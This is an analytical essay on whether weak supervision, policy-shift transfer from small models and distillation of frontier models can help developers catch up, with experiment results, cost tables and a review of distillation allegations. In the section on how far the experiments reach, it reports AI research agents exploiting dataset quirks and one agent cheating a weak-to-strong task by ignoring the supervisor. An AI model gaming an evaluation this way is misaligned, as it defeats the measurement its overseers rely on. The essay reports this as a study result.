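One of the paper's examples helps explain this. The problem is to find the last digit of the number of chains of sets that satisfy certain conditions. The weak teacher correctly worked out that the number is 2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + ... + 11¹⁰, then found the last digit of each term. It made one mistake, giving the last digit of 5¹⁰ as 0 instead of 5, so its final answer was wrong. The untrained student took a shortcut that ignored the length of the chains and got 3¹⁰. A filter that checks only final answers treats both attempts as equally bad, but the teacher's is an excellent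 demonstration of how to approach the problem. After training on the teacher's solutions to other problems, the student wrote a solution to this one with a structure similar to the teacher's and got the arithmetic right.

This is what OpenAI meant by elicitation. The student already had the capability to find the last digit of 5¹⁰, and training only had to get it to work through the problem in steps. The 7-billion-parameter student's average response on the AMC grew from 883 to 1,546 tokens, which fits this explanation.

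Some of the improvement may come simply from learning to give a usable answer. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science with four options per question, so random guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter student scored only 14.1% before training, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. After training only on wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which can't have taught it much biology or chemistry, it scored 35.9%.

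Burns and colleagues found something similar in 2023. On seven language tasks, they compared fine-tuning with putting five solved examples in the prompt. The examples helped small models little, but for the largest models they were competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks, which suggests that larger models need less training to use knowledge they already have.

Whether a weak supervisor elicits an old ability or teaches a new one matters for the safety lead, because if it only elicits, pretraining limits how good the student can become. Yuan and colleagues claim that their method lets a student acquire knowledge its base model lacked, but their experiments don't establish this because they scored only one attempt per problem. A better test would be to let the base model try each problem many times. If it sometimes succeeds, it already had the ability but used it unreliably. Yuan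 and colleagues cite research that found this pattern for reinforcement learning, where the trained model's advantage over its base model shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

### Why pretraining has to come first

If weak supervision works by elicitation, it should fail on a model that has not learned anything yet. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved this for a simplified model and then tested it on real ones.

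In the simplified model, the student is an arrow in a space with very many dimensions, and learning means turning the arrow toward the correct direction. The weak supervisor's arrow points only roughly the right way. A student that starts in a random direction is nearly at right angles to the correct one, and with the amount of data Yao and colleagues assume, it makes almost no progress even if all the labels are correct. They represent pretraining as finding the dominant pattern in unlabeled data. If that pattern is relevant to the task, pretraining turns the arrow most of the way before the supervisor provides any labels.

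From there, two forces act on the student. One pulls it toward the truth, and the other is the supervisor's bias. If D is the student's distance from the correct direction, the net pull toward the truth is at least

μD² − φD,

where μ depends on the task and φ is the largest error that the supervisor's labels can introduce. This is positive as long as D is greater than φ/μ. The student therefore keeps improving until it is about that close to the truth, and it can overtake its supervisor on the way. After that, the supervisor's errors hold it back. The formula applies only near the correct direction. The proof guarantees a region of between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees, depending on the details of the model, though in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

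For the test on real models, Yao and colleagues used 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, taken at successive points in pretraining. Models with about a billion parameters supervised them on judging which responses were more helpful or harmless. Roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia failed to beat their supervisor. Later versions did progressively better until performance leveled off.

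This is good evidence, but the experiment's design partly guaranteed the result. The team trained only a final layer on the frozen student, so the student could use only features that pretraining had already produced. The team acknowledges that other theoretical work has found weak-to-strong generalization without pretraining, in special settings. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports the same general view with a different mathematical model, in which the student uses its prior knowledge to decide what to ask the supervisor.

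For anyone hoping to catch up with the frontier, this means that a weak supervisor can replace part of post-training but none of pretraining.

### Supervision by criticism

A supervisor that can't solve a problem may notice that a solution ignores one of the problem's conditions. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticize the answer, and the strong model revise it. They first tested this without any training. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, criticism from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini raised the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4's score from 61.6% to 72.1%. On 60 AIME problems, criticism from a model that could solve only 40% of them raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems.

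It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the criticism. When Jin and colleagues gave Phi-4 sixteen tries at each IFEval prompt, at least one succeeded 77.8% of the time without criticism and 90.8% of the time with it. When they reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any, the rate was still 88.0%. Much of the improvement on this test may therefore come from having a second attempt. On GPQA, by contrast, the worst critiques eliminated the benefit. The experiments do not include the natural comparison of letting the strong model review its own answer.

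To make the improvement permanent, Jin and colleagues trained the strong model to respond without a critique as it would have responded with one. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, so this method also uses true answers. Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval. On a set of 121 GPQA questions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 38.2% to a best of 42.7% during ten rounds of training, but fell to 39.3% by the last round. Since the team picked the best round using the same questions, the lasting gain in science reasoning may be close to zero.

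*Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak model's mistakes, rather than its judgments, to improve a stronger model. The weak model is an earlier version of the strong one. During training, the method blends the two models' scores for each possible next token and keeps the correct token as the target. Because the weak model still gives certain wrong tokens relatively high scores, the blend makes those tokens more probable, and training then lowers their scores more strongly. On models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this improved results by up to 5.9 points in mathematics and 4.4 in coding over ordinary fine-tuning. The method needs a correct solution to every training problem, so it makes good data more useful but can't replace it.

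In *Allspark*, the weak model itself contributes parts of the reasoning. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning with a frozen copy of itself as partner, and a stronger model replaces that copy only after training. The strong model therefore generates nothing during training, which avoids the step that uses the most compute in reinforcement learning on a large model.

### How far the experiments reach

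Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and short questions with easily checked answers. The experiments with worked solutions used only students from the Qwen2.5 family, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to other subjects, and that a weak teacher may be unable to produce well-structured reasoning in complex ones. Burns and colleagues did train GPT-4, which was at the frontier in 2023, but their language tasks required only a yes or no answer.

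The best evidence about production models is Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Two researchers spent a week tuning four known methods for training Qwen3-4B-Base with a 0.5-billion-parameter chat model as its teacher, and reached a PGR of 23% on a chat dataset. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 97%, which cost about $18,000. Their best method reached a PGR of 94% in mathematics and 47% in coding, but their second-best method made coding performance worse.

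When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company thinks this may be because the trial was an early one that tested only one idea with a simple scoring method. It also notes that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they are given. A method can fit one pair of small models too closely, especially after a search like this one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, presents the project's results mainly as a sign that AI can already do this kind of research. That could matter for the safety lead too, because if a few days and $18,000 are enough to find a much better method for small models, a poor result on a large one may soon be improved on.

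In one of the attempts to cheat, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak supervisor. Anthropic disqualified the entry, but it suggests that a supervisor may need to contribute little when the strong model can already solve the problem.

A later experiment had more success on a larger model. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 design training for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, though the aim was to make Opus safer, not more capable.

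None of these experiments involved long agentic tasks, in which a model works for hours with tools and has to recover from its mistakes. Worked solutions may be much harder to get for these tasks. A teacher that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot repair its errors, would complete a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time. Keeping only its successes would leave almost nothing to train on. Its failures might still be useful, as they were in mathematics, but an attack on a computer network could fail at the third step and provide no examples of the other 97. A critic would need less skill than a teacher, since the strong model performs the task, but Jin and colleagues tested critics only on single answers.

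## Reusing a small model's reinforcement learning in a larger one

The main expense of reinforcement learning is having the model generate attempts, so one way to save money is to train a small model and carry the result over to a large one. Feng and colleagues do this with a method called Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD). Their study is a good test of premise 2 because it also reports what ordinary reinforcement learning costs on the same large model.

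The method needs two copies of the small model, one saved before its reinforcement learning and one saved after. The large model writes a response to a problem. At each point in the response, the two small copies give their probabilities for the 16 tokens that the large model finds most likely to come next. Each of these tokens then gets the reward

log p(after) − log p(before).

The policy shift measures how reinforcement learning changed the probability the small model assigns to each token. It is positive for tokens that became more likely and negative for tokens that became less likely. Training pushes the large model's probabilities in the same direction. Nobody has to check the large model's answers, and the copies of the small model only process existing text, which is much faster than generating it.

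### Why the shift can replace the reward

In its textbook form, reinforcement learning balances two aims. The model earns a reward r(y) for each response y, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and pays a penalty for drifting away from its original probabilities. Let p₀(y) be the small model's probability of writing y before training and p(y) its probability now. Training maximizes the average of

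r(y) − β log [p(y) / p₀(y)],

where β determines how heavily drift counts.

Suppose training reaches the best possible balance, with probabilities p₁. Then nobody could improve the average by moving a little probability from one response to another. This means that the expression must have the same value for every response, since otherwise it would pay to move probability toward the responses with higher values. If we call this value c and rearrange, we get

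log [p₁(y) / p₀(y)] = r(y)/β − c/β.

The left side is the policy shift, and the right side is the original reward divided by one constant, minus another. Neither constant changes how the reward ranks responses to a problem, so the two saved copies preserve that ranking even if the program that checked the answers is gone. Direct preference optimization, which the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3, relies on the same identity.

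Direct-OPD gives the large model this shift as its reward, with a penalty of strength α for drifting from its own original probabilities, q₀. By the same argument, the best result is

q₁(y) ∝ q₀(y) × [p₁(y) / p₀(y)]^(1/α),

where ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to one. Substituting the reward back in gives q₀(y) × exp[r(y)/αβ], which is where reinforcement learning with the original reward and a drift penalty of αβ would have taken the large model. In theory, then, the large model loses nothing by learning from the small model's shift.

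Real training does not meet these conditions. Feng and colleagues set the drift penalty to zero in their reinforcement learning runs, so β is zero and the formula does not strictly apply to them. Training also stops before it reaches the optimum. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the identity in *Waypoint-OPD* to motivate a refinement of the method, but they explicitly do not assume that real training reaches the optimum. The shift for a whole response is the sum of the shifts for its tokens, but Direct-OPD rewards each token only for its own shift and ignores its effect on later ones. The derivation is a good reason to try the method, but only experiments can show whether it works.

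### One token by hand

Suppose the large model is halfway through a solution and has three plausible next words. These probabilities are invented:

| Next word | Small model before | Small model after | After ÷ before | Large model before | Large model after copying | Large model after policy shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therefore | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | 70% | 45% | 33.9% |
| Check | 10% | 40% | 4 | 25% | 40% | 64.5% |
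| Maybe | 30% | 15% | 0.5 | 5% | 15% | 1.6% |

The rewards are the natural logarithms of the ratios: −0.29 for "Therefore", 1.39 for "Check" and −0.69 for "Maybe". With α = 1, the formula multiplies the large model's original probabilities by the ratios, which gives 52.5, 100 and 2.5. Dividing each by their sum, 155, gives the last column. A stronger drift penalty changes the probabilities less, and with α = 2 the results are 53.1%, 43.8% and 3.1%.

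Copying means training the large model to match the small model's final probabilities. In this example, it raises the large model's probability of "Maybe" from 5% to 15%. Reinforcement learning lowered the small model's probability of that word, but it had started far too high. Copying therefore transfers the small model's remaining flaws along with what it learned, while subtracting the "before" copy removes most of those flaws.

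Feng and colleagues found the same problem in practice. Their helper, JustRL-1.5B, had scored 28.5% on the 2024 AIME before its reinforcement learning. Copying the helper lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter student, R1-Distill-7B, from 56.7% to about 50%, close to the helper's final score. Using the policy shift instead raised the student's score to 63.1%.

The test has only 30 problems, so a gain of 6.4 points is about two problems. But the team averaged scores over 32 attempts at each problem, and the same shift raised the student from 40.5% to 48.8% on the 2025 test. It also raised Qwen3-4B, which was already far ahead of the helper, from 72.5% to 77.6% on the 2024 test. A second helper with a different training history improved both students the team tried it on, though this helper scored 72.5%, higher than either student.

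### What the transfer really costs

The transfer takes 32 GPU-hours. Feng and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter helper of their own, which took 32 A100s about 160 hours. Reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model took about 320 hours. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, a group that wants to improve the larger model has these options:

| Route | Helper's training (GPU-hours) | Large model's training (GPU-hours) | Total (GPU-hours) | Cost |
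|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the large model | 0 | 10,240 | 10,240 | $15,360 |
| Train a helper, then transfer | 5,120 | 32 | 5,152 | $7,728 |
| Download both copies of a helper, then transfer | 0 | 32 | 32 | $48 |

A group that trains its own small model therefore saves about half. It can get the 320-fold saving only if it can download a suitable small model in two versions, from before and after reinforcement learning.

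The table does not show the cost of reaching 63.1%, because that score comes from the ready-made JustRL helper and the costs come from the team's own helper. The team tested its own helper on the 2025 AIME, where shifts from 600 or more steps of reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter student above what direct reinforcement learning had achieved in a similar time. The shift after 300 steps was weaker, so a group can't save much more by cutting the helper's training short.

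The comparison with Polaris, in which 32 GPU-hours match at least 5,376, leaves out the compute used to train the helper, JustRL. Feng and colleagues do not report that amount, but if it was similar to what their own helper took, the total would be about 5,152 GPU-hours and nearly all of the saving would disappear. This is not surprising, since the helper has 1.5 billion parameters and the student only 1.7 billion. Most of the saving came from using a helper that somebody else had already trained.

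These runs also suggest that small models save less training time than their size implies. The larger model has nearly five times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its training took only twice as long. If the same held for the worked solutions of Yuan and colleagues, a group that trained its own teacher would need 54% of the original time instead of about a quarter.

Reusing the helper saves more compute. Feng and colleagues applied the JustRL shift to three students without retraining the helper. If a group trained one helper and used it on ten 7-billion-parameter models, it would need 5,440 GPU-hours instead of 102,400, about a nineteenth. Few outsiders have ten models to improve, but frontier developers release a new generation every few months and could benefit repeatedly. Transfer that needs so little compute may therefore help them as much as it helps the groups behind them.

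The transfer itself is still cheap for somewhat larger student models. Hou and colleagues measured 66.8 GPU-hours for Direct-OPD on an 8-billion-parameter model, using H20 chips and much longer responses. A group may have to repeat the transfer with different settings, but ten attempts at 32 GPU-hours each would cost under $500.

### Training toward the combined model

A slightly different method uses the formula for the best result to calculate the ideal probabilities, then trains the large model to match them. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* calls this method W2S-OPD. At each token, it takes the scores that a frozen copy of the large model gives to the possible next tokens, adds the change that reinforcement learning made to the small model's scores, and converts the sums into probabilities. These probabilities serve as an artificial teacher, which the large model learns to copy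 on its own responses. The target has the same mathematical form as Direct-OPD's.

The student was Qwen3-8B, and the helper was a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. The student's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.1% to 68.9%. The helper itself scored 62.0%, and training the student to copy it gave 62.1%. The student also improved from 38.9% to 56.5% on graduate-level science questions, although all the training problems were mathematical. Training took 100 steps of 1,043 seconds each on two B200s, or about 58 GPU-hours on a much faster chip than the A100. This again excludes the helper's own 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

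Much of the student's 42.8-point improvement for 58 GPU-hours may consist of recovering an ability it already had, so weak supervision may have replaced much less of post-training than the figure suggests. The student's developer, Alibaba, had already trained it to reason at length by distilling it from a much larger model, and the experiment ran it in "non-thinking" mode, with the long reasoning turned off. This makes a very large difference. Hou and colleagues report 21.7% on the 2024 AIME for Qwen3-4B in this mode before reinforcement learning, while Feng and colleagues report 72.5% for Qwen3-4B, apparently with the reasoning on.

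An analysis of the tokens that the shift affects most supports this view. Among the 1% of tokens with the largest shifts in 200 of the student's solutions, 15.7% involved planning, compared with 8.6% of all tokens. Only 24.0% involved carrying out calculations, compared with 40.7% of all tokens. So the helper mainly affected how the student organized its work, as one would expect if training elicits an existing ability.

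W2S-OPD can also work without reinforcement learning. The difference between two ordinary Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, raised the 8-billion-parameter student's average on four mathematics tests from 17.0% to 23.0%. This counts as weak-to-strong training because both helpers were worse than the student, and both are free to download. But the helper trained with reinforcement learning raised the same average to 51.8%, so most of the benefit is lost without reinforcement learning.

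### Keeping the original reward

A policy shift contains only what the small model learned, so neither Direct-OPD nor W2S-OPD rewards a large model for discovering better strategies on its own. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) address this in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* by running reinforcement learning on the large model itself, with a program that checks its answers, and using the small model only to speed up the training.

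In ordinary reinforcement learning, each token produces a gradient, an arrow showing how to change the scores of the possible next tokens. The small model's policy shift gives a second arrow. Park and colleagues split the first arrow into a part that lies along the second and a part at right angles to it. They lengthen the part along the shift by 50%, for example from 2 to 3, and leave the other part unchanged.

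The method also lengthens the part of the gradient along the shift when that part points the opposite way, although it phases this change in. This happens when the answer checker rewards something that the small model's training discouraged, and lengthening that part helps the large model move away from the small model's behavior faster. When the original gradient is zero, so is the altered one. The small model can therefore change how quickly the large model learns, but it does not add a separate training goal.

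The student reached the helper's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than ordinary reinforcement learning. Each update takes 11.9% longer, so the time saved is roughly 25% to 63%. Having to train the helper first could easily cancel this saving. The main benefit is that the student can far surpass its helper. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a helper that solved 29% helped an 8-billion-parameter student reach about 88%.

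Park and colleagues also compared several methods using 4-billion-parameter helpers and 8-billion-parameter students. The scores are percentages. Those for trained students are averaged over five points during training, which favors methods that learn quickly.

| Model or method | AIME 2024 | Logic puzzles | String puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| Student before training | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 13.2 |
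| Reinforcement learning alone | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 | 45.4 |
| Copying the helper | 46.9 | 55.0 | 35.1 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the helper's correct solutions | 45.4 | 62.5 | 38.0 | 48.6 |
| Direct-OPD | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 | 37.8 |
| W2S-OPD | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 | 49.2 |
| On-Policy Reverse Distillation | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 | 60.8 |

Direct-OPD did worse than copying here, contrary to what Feng and colleagues found. One reason may be that these students began well below their helpers, so copying could improve them a lot. But Hou and colleagues also used students that began below the helper, and in their mathematics tests Direct-OPD beat copying at all three student sizes. Park and colleagues took the settings for Direct-OPD from the original paper, and acknowledge that the method is sensitive to them. This suggests that Direct-OPD can work well but needs tuning for each pair of models.

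The students for the two kinds of puzzle were real base models. Direct-OPD raised one of them from 11.0% to 49.2% on the logic puzzles without checking any of its answers, which is better evidence for premise 2 than the results with Qwen3's reasoning turned off. But the best method in the table is also one of the most compute-intensive, because the large model has to generate its own attempts and learn from a reward. This means groups with more computing power can get more out of the same helper.

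### How small the helper can be

The case for cheapness depends on using a helper much smaller than the student. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, tried many helpers on the same student, Qwen3-8B, which averaged 18.4% on eight mathematics tests before training. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Helper and its training | Helper before | Helper after | Student after |
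|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning | 8.9 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 17.8 | 36.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 44.7 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, longer reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 50.1 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-7B, reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8 | 43.9 | 50.7 |

With a Qwen3 helper, the student always ended within four points of the helper's final score. The smallest helper gained 16.2 points from its own training but raised the student's score by only 9.8. With the Skywork helper, the student ended nearly seven points ahead, but that helper was almost as large as the student.

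Hou and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They used one 4-billion-parameter helper, which averaged 56.1% on seven mathematics tests, with students of 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. The largest student is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. After Direct-OPD, the students scored 54.0%, 57.6% and 56.0%. Student size made little difference, which suggests that the helper largely determined the result.

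Students that start ahead of the helper can still improve, as those of Feng and colleagues did. But a tiny helper probably can't bring a very large base model to its best performance. A group with such a model would have to either train a larger helper with reinforcement learning, which costs more, or train the large model directly. The published experiments do not show how much larger the helper must be as the student grows, so nobody can yet calculate the saving for a frontier model.

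Hou and colleagues found an improvement that takes little extra compute. They save a third copy of the helper halfway through its reinforcement learning and compare how its preferences changed in the first and second halves. The method ignores a shift if the two changes point in opposite directions and gives it less weight if they agree only partly. This raised the students' mathematics averages by another 1.6 to 2.2 points. A group relying on downloads can use the method only if the helper's developer also published a copy from the middle of training.

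### When the shift misleads

The shift is informative only where the small model has learned something relevant. Suppose the large model writes a token that the small model would almost never write, and training raised the small model's probability for that token from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The reward for this tenfold increase is 2.3, more than "Check" received in the example above. But both probabilities are so small that the change may be an accident of training.

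Feng and colleagues encountered this problem with long responses. They trained mostly on the first 2,048 tokens of each response, although they tested the models on responses of up to 31,744. When they extended training to about 6,000 tokens, the student averaged 45.6% on the two AIME tests, compared with 48.8% for the shorter limit. They attribute the lower score to the small model's shift, which becomes large but unreliable late in a response because the text is unlike the small model's own. Training on only the early tokens still moved the student's later tokens in the helper's direction.

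The drift penalty reduces the problem by keeping the student near its original behavior, but too strong a penalty prevents the student from learning. The best strength differed between pairs of models. Feng and colleagues also built a controller that strengthens the penalty by 1% when the average reward is positive and weakens it by 1% when the average is negative. A higher reward did not reliably mean a better student, so a developer needs some problems with known answers to check whether training is working.

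A helper can also pass on irrelevant changes. In one of Park and colleagues' puzzles, reinforcement learning had taught the helper to write much shorter responses. The student quickly became brief too, and its score stalled at 52.5%. The team then replaced the "before" copy of the helper with one saved after 30 steps, when its responses had already become shorter. This removed most of the change in length from the shift, and the student reached 89.5%. The subtraction isolates whatever training changed in the helper, which could include its willingness to refuse requests as well as its skill.

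Transfer between generations of models can fail completely. Wu and colleagues found that shifts from Qwen3 helpers changed the scores of Qwen2.5 students by only −2.5 to +2.7 points. One student improved on its training problems but remained near zero on new ones. With a Qwen2.5 model as the "before" copy, the students gained 2.3 to 6.7 points. In the other direction, helpers based on Qwen2.5 worked very well on a Qwen3 student. Wu and colleagues also found that the distance between two models' probabilities did not predict whether transfer would succeed.

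Most of the large gains are in mathematics. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, Hou and colleagues, and *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, 8-billion-parameter students with 4-billion-parameter helpers gained about 27 to 35 points on average in mathematics but only about 2 to 10 in coding, partly because they started with much higher coding scores. Park and colleagues tested a task in which a model uses visual tools over several turns. Their method raised a 7-billion-parameter student from 54.8% to 67.5%, compared with 64.4% for reinforcement learning alone. The task is closer to the work of an AI agent than a mathematics problem is, but still far from attacking a computer network for hours.

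All of the students in these experiments were Alibaba's Qwen models or derived from them, partly because the methods require models that divide text into tokens in the same way. The methods compare the probabilities that different models give to the same token. A group with a large base model from another developer would need a small model that uses the same tokens, in versions from before and after reinforcement learning, or would have to train one itself.

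## Copying from stronger models: the distillation campaigns and how much they explain

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers without needing its weights, dominates the policy debate about how others catch up with the frontier. American companies and government agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale. Stopping it would do little to protect the frontier developers' lead unless it explains much of China's progress. If it explains most of that progress, the lead depends mainly on who can use their models, and weak supervisors matter much less.

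### The allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), this broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, since it does not sell Claude in China. MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges and mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding and using tools as an agent. Moonshot wanted similar skills, along with data analysis and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek, which accounted for a tiny share, had Claude grade answers, which can provide the reward for reinforcement learning, and answer politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censors would accept.

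Anthropic made larger claims later in the year. In June it accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts (Morales, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, 2026). In September it published new figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 summarized in *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* ("Secretly forwarding user requests to Claude?", 2026).

OpenAI accused Moonshot in the same month. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a campaign to obtain the reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before answering, which the company hides from users. OpenAI noticed the campaign on July 1 and stopped it on July 28. By then it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. It attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and did not know whether the rest was related.

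The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the broadest accusation on September 8. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

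| Date of claim | Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges from April to June |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges from May to July |
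| September 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Moonshot, for part of the activity | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25 |
| September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | Six companies | Billions of tokens since at least late 2024 |

The rows are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figure is far smaller than Anthropic's, but a student model can learn much more from a full record of another model's reasoning than from an ordinary answer.

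Some of the exchanges Anthropic reported may have served a purpose besides training. According to 金融界, Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using Kimi were reading Claude's answers. Moonshot could have kept those answers for training, but it could also have forwarded the requests because it was short of computing power or wanted to give its customers better answers. We therefore can't infer from the number of exchanges how much training data Moonshot obtained.

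### Checking the advisory against the calendar

The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and its reasoning model, R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
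| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Eight of the twelve came out after R1, and at least three came out after the period the agencies give. The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano," are not names of OpenAI products. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.

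The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times that year, so Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the new R1 and GPT-5 to a late version of V3. If so, most of the list is irrelevant to the original models, which first convinced many people that China had nearly caught up.

The best-known number in the dispute is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek said it cost to train V3. The agencies call this figure misleading because it excludes the cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation, and *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) treats this as the advisory's strongest criticism. DeepSeek itself wrote that the figure covers only the final training run and not earlier research and experiments. But of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller relative were available before V3 came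 out, so the others could not have supplied data for it.

The list does even less to explain R1, which reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o do not, so they would have been poor teachers of that skill. The obvious teacher was o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI first released in September 2024, but it is not on the list. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had already claimed in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Newsday. He may have been right, but the advisory adds little support for his claim.

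The entries for other companies have similar problems. The agencies list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI released that model's weights for anyone to use. They also list GPT-3, a 2020 model from which Moonshot could hardly have gained much in 2025. They report that MiniMax improved its M2 model with Gemini 3 Pro, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after M2 came out, so this too makes sense only for a later version. They also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write its own software, which is not distillation, though it may have broken Anthropic's rules.

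The campaigns may still have happened, and the agencies may have good intelligence but have compiled their list carelessly. However, the list is unreliable, and it is all that readers can check.

### What the accusers have published

Anthropic has given the most detail. It says it identified the companies by IP addresses, other data attached to the requests, and in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and some led to individual DeepSeek researchers. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

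These are the right kinds of evidence, but Anthropic described them without publishing the data. It ends its February post by saying that it is making the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, yet the only sample is one prompt similar to those it saw. OpenAI published less. Johnson notes that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence or reasoning for blaming Moonshot, and that the company declined to share more "for security reasons." Some secrecy is reasonable, because the details would help the next distiller avoid detection, but it leaves readers relying on the accusers' word for the attributions.

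The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with technological competition, wants a firm response to the distillation campaigns. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, it adds up Anthropic's figures from February and June to get at least 44.8 million exchanges, but it describes this total as allegations from the provider that nobody has independently verified.

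The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the companies it names, and it used the February post to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. But three rivals are unlikely to have all invented the same problem. OpenAI and Google reported distillation campaigns in the same month, and Google described one with 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

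China's internet regulator seems to have taken at least part of the September report seriously. It is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The investigation concerns customers' data rather than distillation, and it doesn't by itself show that either company sent the data. But if Moonshot did forward the requests, Anthropic was right about that part.

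The best public evidence comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed over 300 papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents, and AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and built 10,750 training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used plans written by GPT-4o to train a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

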